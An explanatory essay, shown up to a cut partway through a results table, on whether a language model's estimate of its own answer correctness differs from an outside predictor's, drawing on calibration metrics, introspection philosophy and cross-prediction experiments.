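# Does It Matter Whether an AI Model Knows Its Own Reliability or Is Merely Predicted From Outside?

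## What is the difference between knowing your own reliability and having it predicted?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones, so people who rely on it want a correctness estimate, a probability that a given answer is right. The estimate can come from the model itself or from a separate system that has only studied the model's record. Researchers disagree about whether the source matters if the estimate is good. The dispute bears on when a model should say "I don't know", what it takes to call a model honest, and whether people can draw out what a model has learned about matters they cannot check themselves.

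Suppose someone asks a model, the target model, which US state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It answers Idaho and gives a self-estimate of 60%, meaning a 60% chance that its answer is right. A second system, the outside predictor, also gives 60%. It has never read the target model's internal state, but it has the question and a log of the target model's earlier answers, each marked right or wrong. Over thousands of further questions, the two are equally accurate. What, if anything, does the target model have that the outside predictor lacks?

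Real experiments come close to this. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. After the same training, Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba, predicted Llama's correctness with 78.2% accuracy. With roughly 3,500 test questions, a gap this small could be due to chance.

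### What "equally accurate" means

An estimator is calibrated when its probabilities agree with actual frequencies. Of all the answers to which it assigns 0.4, 40% are right, and likewise at every other value. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the estimates into bins, take the gap in each bin between the average estimate and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

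$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of right answers in the bin, and conf is the average estimate in the bin. An ECE of zero is perfect. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, warn that ECE is sensitive to the width of the bins, so a small difference in ECE between two papers means little.

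Calibration alone is a weak requirement. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) illustrates this with a model that is right 60% of the time. An estimator that assigns 0.6 to each of the model's answers is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which answers to trust.

The constant estimator lacks discrimination, which is commonly measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often just AUC). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains. A constant estimate therefore scores 0.5, the same as guessing, while a perfect ranking scores 1.

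Take 100 questions, of which the target model gets 60 right, and three estimators.

| Estimator | Estimates | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.6 on all 100 answers | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sorting | 0.9 on 50 answers (45 right), 0.3 on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.81 |
| Inflated | 1.0 wherever the sorting estimator gives 0.9, and 0.8 wherever it gives 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The AUROC of 0.81 comes from comparing each right answer with each wrong one. With 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, there are 2,400 pairs. In 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, the right answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.3. Another 750 pairs are ties, which count as half each and add 375. The total is 1,950 out of 2,400. The inflated estimator ranks the answers in the same order, so its AUROC is the same. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes this point for a model that raises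 all its confidences by an equal amount.

Suppose a user discards every answer with an estimate below 0.5. With the flat or the inflated estimator, the user keeps all 100 answers, 40 of them wrong. With the sorting estimator, the user keeps 50, and only 5 are wrong. Anyone with a sample of graded answers can easily repair the inflated estimator by mapping 1.0 back to 0.9 and 0.8 back to 0.3, but the flat one can't be repaired because it gives every answer the same estimate. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROCs on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, so the sorting estimator is about as good as real ones get.

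In the rodeo case, the self-estimates and the outside predictions have the same ECE and the same AUROC. They also do equally well at any cut-off a user might choose, which equal AUROCs alone would not guarantee. They can still disagree on individual questions, because two estimators can both have an AUROC of 0.81 and assign 90% confidence to different answers.

### How researchers obtain a self-estimate

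The simplest way to get a model's own estimate of its reliability is to ask for it. Researchers call the answer stated confidence (or verbal confidence), and it may be a percentage or a phrase from a fixed scale, such as "Almost certain". This method works even on models whose makers show users only the text, not the probabilities. But according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, asked plainly for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. They are close to a flat estimator, which gives every answer the same figure, with that figure set far too high. Larger models do better. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, forms a representation of confidence just after its answer,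 before any request for a rating, and uses it when asked for one.

Two other methods come from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. In P(True), the model judges an answer it has already given. The researchers show it the question, its answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False, and read off the probability it assigns to (A), so the model never has to put its confidence into words. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and was near 50% for typical answers. With twenty examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and on short-answer tasks the judgements improved further when the model could see several other answers it had sampled to the same question. Xiao and colleagues use a close variant, in which they ask for "yes" or "no" and take the probability of "yes".

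P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's prediction, made before it answers, of how likely it is to be right. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question 30 times, with some randomness in the choice of words. If 20 answers were right, they added 20 training examples labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then attached an extra output to the model and trained the whole network on these labels, so that it learned to return something near 20/30 from the question alone. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave the rodeo question, which comes from their paper, a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall of fame before the question.

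This P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on unseen trivia questions, but after training on trivia alone, it reached only 0.606 on a story-completion test. A high P(IK) also does not always indicate knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give a counterexample that they credit to Owain Evans, an AI researcher. A model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 will be right about 75% of the time if it picks integers at random.

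P(True) concerns a fact about the world, such as whether Idaho is the right answer, even when the model itself proposed Idaho, while P(IK) concerns whether this particular model can answer the rodeo question. Kadavath and colleagues admit, though, that a model in P(IK) training may be learning how hard a question is in general, which an outside predictor could learn just as well. They tried to separate general difficulty from the model's own ability by comparing two models. The labels for P(IK) are the target model's own graded answers, so this estimate comes from a record, as the outside predictor's does. It is a self-estimate because the target model's network computes it.

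### Information present, used and reported

"The model knows that its answer is unreliable" can mean that the information is present inside the model, that the model can use it, or that the model reports it. These claims are easy to confuse, but the evidence for each is different.

Evidence that a model contains information about its own correctness usually comes from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If the probe can tell right answers from wrong ones, the activations contain that information. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts news events. The probes had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the model's stated confidence.

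But researchers build the probe, and its success shows that they can extract the information, not that the model uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* and draw a parallel with human vision. Scientists can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorize it. A language model can show the same split. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), researchers looked for a model's internal representation of how expert its conversation partner was. A probe read it best at layer 8, where changing it had no effect on the model's behaviour. Changes began to have an effect only near layer 36. The study covered one model and 28 base conversations, so it shows little more than that such a split can occur.

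To show that a model uses the information a probe finds in its activations, researchers have to intervene. One method, which *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts, is to delete that information and see whether behaviour changes. A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the deletion affects behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, intervened on confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. From earlier trials they computed the average difference in activations between high and low confidence, then added or subtracted it while the model worked through 500 new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of them under the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

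That is good evidence that the model uses something very like confidence. I would not call it exactly confidence, because the team sorted the earlier trials by how far the model's confidence in its best option exceeded its confidence in abstaining. The direction they added may therefore include some inclination to abstain that is separate from confidence.

 

In the paper's own breakdown, shifted confidence accounted for 67.1% of the effect and a change in the rule for acting on confidence accounted for 26.2%.

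A model can have information about its reliability, and even use it, without reporting it accurately. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that in the small models that give near-maximum percentages, the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next tokens still separates right answers from wrong ones far better than the percentages do. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence on a verbal scale, and later had them choose between giving the answer to a user and abstaining. The ratings were a weak guide to correctness, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probabilities that the same models gave to their answers. The ratings predicted the later choice distinctly better than they predicted correctness. A model that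 reports 60% confidence in "Idaho" may therefore be reporting how ready it is to commit to that answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

### Two views of the matched case

On the accuracy-only view, the outside predictor in the rodeo case lacks nothing that matters. People use a correctness estimate to decide whether to accept an answer, check it, pass the question to an expert or refuse, and these decisions require only a number. If an outside prediction is as good as the self-estimate at every cut-off, then over many questions using it instead lets through the same share of errors for the same number of checks, referrals and refusals. Xiao and colleagues accordingly count any system that gives a confidence in an answer as a "correctness model", whether it is a prompt, a probe or a separate model, and they see no obvious reason why a prediction should be better because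 the same network produced the answer. People treat human experts this way too. A surgeon's feeling about an operation deserves weight to the extent that such feelings have proved right, and if the hospital's statistics forecast the outcome equally well, the patient loses nothing by relying on the statistics.

On the privileged-access view, the outside predictor's 60 describes how the target model tends to do on questions like this one, while the target model's 60, if it comes from the state that produced "Idaho", describes this answer. The model reaches that state by a route that others lack or can use only less reliably. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) frames the empirical question as whether models have internal correctness signals that external models cannot access. The difference between the two figures may never show while new questions resemble the logged ones. But if someone retrains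 the target model or adds a misleading document to its prompt, the log is out of date and the model's state is not. There is no log for questions that nobody can grade, and those are the ones on which people would most like to learn what the model has picked up. On this view, honesty also requires that a model's words depend on what the model itself takes to be true, and an outside predictor can be right every time without providing any evidence that they do.

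## When does an estimate about oneself count as first-person knowledge?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) distinguishes two ways in which knowledge of one's own mind could be special. It may be less open to error than other knowledge, or it may come through a method that nobody else can use. Most philosophers accept both claims, but neither implies the other. A method that only one person can use could still often be wrong, and a man could know his moods better than anyone else does simply because he is always there to observe himself.

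In *Varieties of Privileged Access*, Alston (1971) sorted claims about the security of self-knowledge by strength. A person is infallible about her present thoughts if her beliefs about them cannot be mistaken. Those beliefs are indubitable if nobody could have grounds for doubting them, and incorrigible if nobody else could ever show that she was mistaken, even if she was. Alston denied that a mere inability to doubt is an advantage. Small children cannot doubt their parents, but this does not put them in a better position to know things. Nor does near-maximum confidence put small chat models in a better position to know things when they give it whatever they have answered.

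Few philosophers now defend the view that people are infallible about all their own mental states. In the encyclopedia's example, Kate trusts her therapist and believes him when he mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her mother, so she is wrong about her own attitude. But many philosophers still accept that people know their own mental states more securely than they know the world through their senses.

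None of these claims gives the target model an advantage in the rodeo case, because we assume its 60% estimate is exactly as accurate as the outside predictor's. If the target model has a privilege, it must lie in how the model reaches its estimate or concern something other than whether "Idaho" is right.

### Correctness and confidence

Alston writes about access to mental states, but whether the answer "Idaho" is correct is not a mental state. It depends on when a hall of fame opened, so someone who has read the Wikipedia article can be sure the answer is right while knowing nothing about the model that gave it. P(IK), the prediction a model makes before answering, raises the same problem. It concerns the model's ability to answer correctly, which depends on facts outside the model.

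A model's 0.6 confidence that the hall of fame is in Idaho, by contrast, is a fact about the model, and would be one even if the hall of fame were in Utah.

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.6 in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. One reporter gives the model's confidence, 0.6, for every answer. Another ignores the model, looks up every answer, and gives 1 to those that are right and 0 to those that are wrong. The table shows each reporter's average squared error, first as an estimate of correctness (1 or 0) and then as an estimate of the model's confidence (always 0.6).

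| Reporter | Error about correctness | Error about confidence |
|---|---|---|
| States the model's confidence | 0.24 | 0 |
| Looks up the answers | 0 | 0.24 |

Both errors equal (60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.24. The reporter with the encyclopedia predicts correctness most accurately, but its estimates are no guide to the model's mind. Self-knowledge can also produce a poor estimate of correctness. If a model has a confidence of 0.95 in answers that are right 60% of the time, a report of 95% correctly describes its confidence but greatly overstates its reliability.

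A model knows its own reliability from the inside only if it registers its confidence and that confidence correlates with being right. Only registering the confidence is self-knowledge in the philosophers' sense. Researchers establish the correlation by grading the model's answers, and an outsider with the grades is at least as well placed as the model to do so.

It is also unclear which state "confidence" refers to in a language model. It could be the probability the model gives to "Idaho", the share of repeated attempts that produce "Idaho", or the internal representation that Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B. These may differ, and anyone who can run the model many times can measure the share of "Idaho" answers without looking inside the model.

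### Four accounts of the 60%

John Locke thought of introspection as a kind of internal sense, and the twentieth-century philosopher David Armstrong proposed a mechanism for it. A scanner in the mind takes a mental state as input and produces a representation of it. The scanner has to be reliable, but its owner need not know how it works. On this account, the 60% is first-person knowledge if it results from a process in the network that takes the model's confidence as input. Gemma's representation of confidence is a fair candidate, since it forms just after the answer and feeds into the later rating, while the outside predictor has no comparable representation.

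But Armstrong allowed that someone could in principle have a scanner connected to another person's mind. Researchers routinely do this with language models, using a separate probe to read a model's activations. If self-knowledge is only inner sense, the model has privileged access to its own states only because of how it happens to be wired, and a researcher with a good probe shares that access.

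Sydney Shoemaker objected to the view that we know our own minds through an inner sense, because a rational creature could then lack that sense. Such a creature would be "self-blind", unable to recognize its beliefs as its own, and would say things like "It's snowing, but I don't believe that it is." Shoemaker thought this impossible. Some small chat models come close to being self-blind about their own confidence, since the percentages they state reflect so little of the information in their token probabilities. Either Shoemaker was wrong or, more plausibly, these models are not rational creatures in his sense.

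Gareth Evans looked in the opposite direction. Someone who wants to say whether she believes there will be a third world war thinks about geopolitics, and not about herself. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the belief to the world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Alex Byrne turned it into a rule of inference:

$$\frac{p}{\text{I believe that } p}$$

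Inferring something from a premise requires believing the premise, so anyone who follows the rule and infers "I believe that $p$" from $p$ reaches a true conclusion, even when $p$ is false. The rule works only in the first person, because "It's snowing, so you believe that it's snowing" is a poor way to learn what someone else believes.

P(True), in which a model judges whether an answer it has already given is true, is close to Evans's procedure. The model considers a question about Idaho, and researchers read its confidence off the result. So an estimate can be first-person knowledge of confidence even though the model attends only to the world. But Byrne's rule applies to outright belief, and critics doubt that it extends to anything held with less than full confidence. A graded version would run from "Idaho is 60% likely" to "I am 60% confident in Idaho". However, the model might take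 the premise from a note in its prompt about how often such answers are right, while its own leaning towards Idaho is much stronger or weaker.

Nishi Shah and David Velleman raised the further difficulty that thinking about a question may create a belief instead of revealing one. This matters for P(True) because the model works through the question again with its answer in view. Its 60% may be a new judgment about Idaho that tells us little about the state that produced "Idaho". The privileged-access view of the rodeo case holds only if the 60% reflects that earlier state.

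Gilbert Ryle, writing in 1949, thought that people learn about themselves in much the way they learn about others, but with more evidence, because they are always present and can "eavesdrop" on their silent monologues. Peter Carruthers has since proposed that a single system for reading minds evolved for dealing with other people, and that we later used it on ourselves. Experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977 gave such views some support. In one, people said they chose a product for its quality, although the products were identical and position had apparently determined the choice. Wilson later accepted that the argument does not cover causes people are conscious of.

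A follower of Ryle would say that the two 60% figures in the matched case are the same sort of knowledge, drawn from slightly different evidence. The target model might produce ten answers to the rodeo question, find that six of them are "Idaho" and estimate 60%, but an outsider who saw the ten answers could do the same. The training for P(IK) also fits this account, since its labels come from a graded record of the model's answers.

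Richard Moran objects that this kind of inference makes people strangers to their own minds. The encyclopedia describes a woman by her son's crib who finds herself thinking "have another" and has to work out whether this is a real longing or a daydream. Moran thinks a person normally says whether she believes something by weighing the reasons for it, rather than inferring it, and that she is entitled to do so because the belief is hers to settle. Akeel Bilgrami takes the related view that a belief is a commitment, and that someone who fails to live up to it should be ready to criticize herself and try to do better.

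If that is right, a model that claims 60% confidence in Idaho is obliged to decline to answer when the user wants at least 70%, to prefer a bet on Idaho to a bet on a coin toss, and to change its figure when a good document turns up. An outside predictor can forecast all this behaviour without having any of these obligations. Kumaran found that reported confidence predicts a later choice to answer or abstain better than it predicts correctness, as one would expect if the ratings worked as commitments. This is weak evidence, because a general readiness to answer could produce both the ratings and the choices.

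Moran's account also has trouble explaining why commitment should amount to knowledge. A belief normally counts as knowledge because it depends on the fact it is about, but a person who makes up her mind creates that fact. The account doesn't help explain how one could know that an answer is correct, since committing to the answer "Idaho" doesn't make it correct.

### A causal link or an advantage over outsiders

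In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They do not require the model to have direct access, or better access than anyone else. Their definition fits philosophical accounts on which people introspect by applying to themselves the same theory of mind they apply to others, though they take no position on how human introspection works.

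In one of their two cases, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it had written it. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do. They attributed the whole description to imitation of human writers.

The other case concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common. People have no such setting, so a model cannot copy what people say about theirs. Comșa and Shanahan had Gemini 1.0 Pro write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "LOW". At 1.5 it wrote of relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains for love, and answered "HIGH". The temperature affects the style of the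 sentence, and the model reaches its answer by reasoning about that style. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, though they present the answers as illustrations and say that the model's judgement was not always accurate.

On their definition, the rodeo estimate is introspective if the model's confidence is about 60% and helped to cause the report. The outside predictor's accuracy is irrelevant. They also suggest that a model could sample several answers that the user doesn't see, measure how similar they are and use the result to report its uncertainty. This method resembles Ryle's view that people learn about themselves much as they learn about others, by observing behavior.

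Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with the example of a sleeping patient. An experimenter takes the patient's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer, and he correctly reports a fever. His internal state caused the report, but few people would say he had introspected. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* traces the problem to the phrase "causal process", because it is easy to invent roundabout processes that should not count as introspection.

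Song and colleagues therefore say that a system introspects when it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The third party must have no special knowledge of the situation. The process can make mistakes, as long as it makes fewer than such a third party would.

They then repeated the temperature test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They requested either a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or a sentence of any kind. They ran every combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, producing 567 sentences per model. After each sentence, the model judged its own temperature.

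The judgements followed the instruction. Every model nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, regardless of the real setting. Three of the four models also answered "HIGH" more often for the imaginary animals than for elephants.

A second study used the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. All four models judged every sentence from its text and a description of the instruction. The study could therefore compare a model reflecting on a sentence it had just written, the same model reading it afresh, and a different model reading it. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did.

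This weakens the temperature example even by Comșa and Shanahan's criteria, which require a self-report to be accurate. However, the models were different, since the older Geminis were no longer available. Comșa and Shanahan had picked Gemini 1.0 Pro because its writing varied more with temperature than its successor's.

Temperature is also an odd test of a model's self-knowledge. The setting acts on the network's output, so it can affect the network only once a chosen word comes back as input. In principle, a model could detect a high temperature by spotting words to which it had given a low probability, and another model, with different probabilities, would be worse at this. The four models evidently gained nothing from this advantage. But the network itself computes its confidence in an answer, so a failure to detect temperature is little evidence that a model cannot report its confidence.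 Song and colleagues allow that larger models may be capable of introspection, and cite an experiment in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could.

Their definition has the strange consequence that a model can stop introspecting without changing. Suppose that the target model reports its confidence through a reliable internal mechanism and that no outsider can match it. The model then counts as introspecting. If, a month later, someone builds an outside predictor that uses little compute and reports the model's confidence equally well, the model no longer counts as introspecting.

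One could answer that the processes "available" to a third party include those that nobody has invented yet. Whether a model introspects would then not change as new methods appear, but no experiment could establish that it does, because someone might always invent a better outside method. Experiments could still refute a claim to introspection by finding a single outside method that does as well without using more computation.

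The clause about computation raises another difficulty, because whether the model introspects would depend on whether we count the computation used to train a probe. A probe on the target model's activations adds almost no computation to running the model, so it may well use less than a written self-report, for which the model has to generate more tokens. If training the probe is also counted, the self-report may use less.

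Alston makes privilege relative too, because he defines it as superiority over the knowledge available to others. This is a reasonable use of the word "privileged", but it does not imply that self-knowledge is relative. If a woman's husband can tell that she is angry as soon and as surely as she can, she has no advantage over him, but she still knows of her anger in her own way. Song and colleagues have a good test of whether asking the model gives people anything they could not get as easily elsewhere. They want the test for that practical purpose, and they admit that it does not fit every intuition about extreme cases. It is less convincing as an account of what goes on in the model.

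Their criterion can't yet settle the rodeo case, because it concerns information about internal states, and we know only that the two systems predict correctness equally well. The near-tie between Llama and Qwen in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues doesn't settle it either. Someone would have to ask both systems how confident the target model is and compare their answers with an independent measure of its confidence. The outside predictor might do badly, because its log of right and wrong answers doesn't include how confident the model was in them.

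### "But is it me?"

Daria Zakharova doubts that model self-reports are about the model in the way first-person knowledge requires. *Missing the Subject* (Zakharova, 2025) starts from Shoemaker's remark that a hungry person has no room for the thought "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" People can be wrong about whether they are hungry, but they do not have to work out whose hunger they are feeling. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. One influential explanation is that this kind of information could only be about the person who has it.

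The temperature reports do not have this immunity. Zakharova compares the model to someone who writes a paragraph about elephants, reads it back and concludes from its confusion that she was anxious when she wrote it. She would conclude the same about a stranger who had written it. The model's evidence is also text that anyone could read, so the question "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?" arises. Zakharova proposes testing whether models judge their own writing better than that of other models. Song and colleagues had already run a similar test.

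The same question arises for some ways of getting the 60%. If the model's P(True) for "Idaho" is 60% whether the answer came from itself or from another model, the estimate is about the answer rather than the model.

The argument is strong against reports that rest on text, but weaker against reports that draw on a representation inside the network, because a reader of the transcript lacks that information. Researchers can separate the two by planting a concept in a model's activations and testing whether the model detects it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this test, which Lederman and Mahowald repeated extensively in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). Immunity is also a contested requirement. On Armstrong's account of self-knowledge, a scanner could pick up another person's state, so requiring immunity means rejecting his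 account.

A model's private signal may still not affect what it says. According to *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, a model learns mostly by predicting text that others wrote, in which "I" refers to somebody else. When it continues a Reddit thread in which users describe their introspection, its own states have little bearing on what should come next. That training gives it no reason to treat its own states as the speaker's. A model could therefore have good access to its confidence but write "I'm fairly sure" because the speaker in the text would.

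Zakharova further argues that a language model has no lasting subject that could introspect, because separate computations, possibly in different data centres, produce each turn of a conversation, and only the text connects them. Comșa and Shanahan had anticipated a similar objection and kept each of their tests within a single response. Zakharova concedes that a subject might exist for just one pass through the network, and that such a subject could perhaps introspect. She also argues that self-monitoring is too common to count as introspection. A network of thermostats monitors its own states, adjusts them and sends reports to its owner's phone, and the word "introspection" would no longer be useful if it covered such a system.

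In *Introspective Machines*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) defend the opposite conclusion. They reject five objections: that training data offer no direct route to self-knowledge, that a model's knowledge is fixed while mental states change, that reinforcement learning (training by reward) distorts what models say about themselves, that models deny having inner experience, and that models merely mimic language. They see deep parallels between human and machine introspection, and suggest that models could become more reliable introspectors than humans because better processing and pattern recognition may give them more sophisticated theories of mind.

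This last suggestion is much closer to Ryle than to Locke. A model that can apply a theory of mind to itself can also apply it to other models, so better theories would improve outside predictions too. If Qwen had the better theory, its account of Llama's mind might be more accurate than Llama's own. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right that machines will describe themselves more accurately than people do, an outside predictor might do just as well.

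## Does a model predict its own correctness better than an outsider does?

To test this, researchers have a target model answer several thousand questions, grade the answers, and train two predictors on the graded answers. One predictor starts as a copy of the target and the other as a different model. Both predict whether the target will answer new questions correctly. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains the logic of this cross-prediction test, though it applies the test to behaviour rather than correctness. Both predictors learn from the same evidence, so the copy should do better if the target has information about its own state that outsiders lack.

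One comparison is not enough, because one of the two models may simply be better at predicting. The remedy is to test both models on themselves and on each other. Write $a_{X\to Y}$ for the AUROC of a predictor that starts from model X and predicts the results of model Y. The average advantage of predicting oneself is then

$$s=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(a_{A\to A}-a_{B\to A})+(a_{B\to B}-a_{A\to B})\bigr]$$

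If A predicts both models better than B does, by the same amount, the first difference rises, the second falls, and $s$ doesn't change. If B's results are easier to predict, both terms of the second difference rise together. Kadavath and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues ran the two main tests. Neither group reports $s$, but it can be calculated from their published figures.

### Two models trained on different text

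To separate what a model knows from how hard a question is in general, Kadavath and colleagues used two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality collection of text. The other was trained on one pass through that collection, along with a larger, lower-quality collection from the web. They trained each model to estimate P(IK), the estimate made before answering, using its own graded answers to trivia questions.

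Many of the questions can't distinguish the two models, because both got them right or both got them wrong. So the researchers looked at the 650 test questions that only A got right and the 826 that only B got right.

| Which model was right | Mean P(IK) given by A | Mean P(IK) given by B |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 46.3% | 40.9% |
| B alone | 40.8% | 47.7% |

Each model gave a higher P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, to the questions it could answer, by about six percentage points. General difficulty cannot explain this, because both models would then have given higher scores to the same questions. But the result is not evidence of privileged access either, because each model learned from its own record, and an outsider who studied model A's record could also have noticed that A is good on sport and bad on opera.

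In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained copies of both A and B on each model's record, to separate the effect of the record from that of the model. The two copies predicted A's results almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.8633 for A and 0.8631 for B. B predicted its own results better than A did, with 0.8717 against 0.8460. The researchers called these findings "mixed but encouraging".

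The average advantage $s$ is 0.013. A and B may tie on A's results only because B is a slightly better predictor in general, which would cancel A's advantage in predicting itself. But with one pair of models and such a small gap, chance could also have produced the whole pattern.

### Llama and Qwen

Xiao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on larger models. Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B wrote full responses to MMLU questions, and a judge model with the answer key graded them. The researchers then trained each model to predict, with a "yes" or "no", whether a response was correct, using about 10,000 of its own graded responses and, separately, the other model's. The two models have the same number of layers and the same width, so training should affect them similarly. The predictors saw only the question in one version of the test and both the question and the response in the other.

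| Predictor and target | Question only: accuracy | Question only: AUROC | With response: accuracy | With response: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen predicts Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama predicts Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Qwen predicts Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Llama predicts Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |

All eight predictors were well calibrated, with ECEs between 0.025 and 0.029.

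The near-tie between 77.6% and 78.2% is less informative than it looks. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU correctly, so a predictor that labeled every answer correct would be right about 78% of the time. For Qwen, which answers 83.5% correctly, it would be right about 83.5% of the time. Measured by accuracy, the predictors that saw only the question had learned almost nothing, so a tie between them is unsurprising.

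AUROC gives no credit for always saying "yes", and by this measure the models had learned something. Self-prediction and outside prediction are also less evenly matched. Llama and Qwen predict Llama's correctness about equally well, but Qwen predicts Qwen's better than Llama does, by 0.031. The average advantage of self-prediction, $s$, is 0.0125, almost exactly the figure from the two models of 2022.

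$s$ is also positive for two pairs of smaller models, at 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. All four values are small and positive, which hints at a real effect. However, the published results give two different scores for Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself from the question alone, 0.719 and 0.730. If repeating the same experiment can change the score by 0.011, an advantage of that size deserves little weight. Any advantage models have in this setting is around 0.01 of AUROC, which few users would notice.

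Once the predictors see the response, the stronger model predicts correctness more accurately. Qwen judges Llama's answers better than Llama does, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.788. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge. A predictor that can work out the right answer can compare it with the response without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. The Gemma 3 family shows the same effect. After training on its own record, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma judged its own answers correctly 68.7% of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, trained on the same record, judged those same answers correctly 83.1% of the time.

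Strength does not fully explain the results. Qwen's lead over Llama is 0.087 on Llama's answers but only 0.054 on Qwen's own, which makes $s$ negative, at about −0.017. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B it is −0.014. These figures are as fragile as the positive ones, but they have a plausible explanation. A model that wrongly associates a hall of fame with Idaho will write "Idaho", and the same association will make "Idaho" look right when the model checks it. A model with different misconceptions is more likely to catch the mistake. Kadavath and colleagues also remark that models tend to find their own answers more plausible. A model may therefore be at a slight disadvantage when checking a finished answer that it wrote itself.

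Training might interfere with whatever access a model has to its own states, so Xiao and colleagues had five smaller models predict their own and one another's correctness without training them to do so. The table gives the AUROCs, with self-predictions in bold.

| Target | Mistral-7B predicts | Qwen2.5-7B predicts | Llama3.1-8B predicts | Qwen3-8B predicts | Gemma3-4B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
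| Mistral-7B | **0.633** | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.844 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.553 | **0.695** | 0.720 | 0.823 | 0.693 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.532 | 0.679 | **0.717** | 0.819 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.506 | 0.710 | 0.716 | **0.794** | 0.633 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.520 | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.822 | **0.587** |

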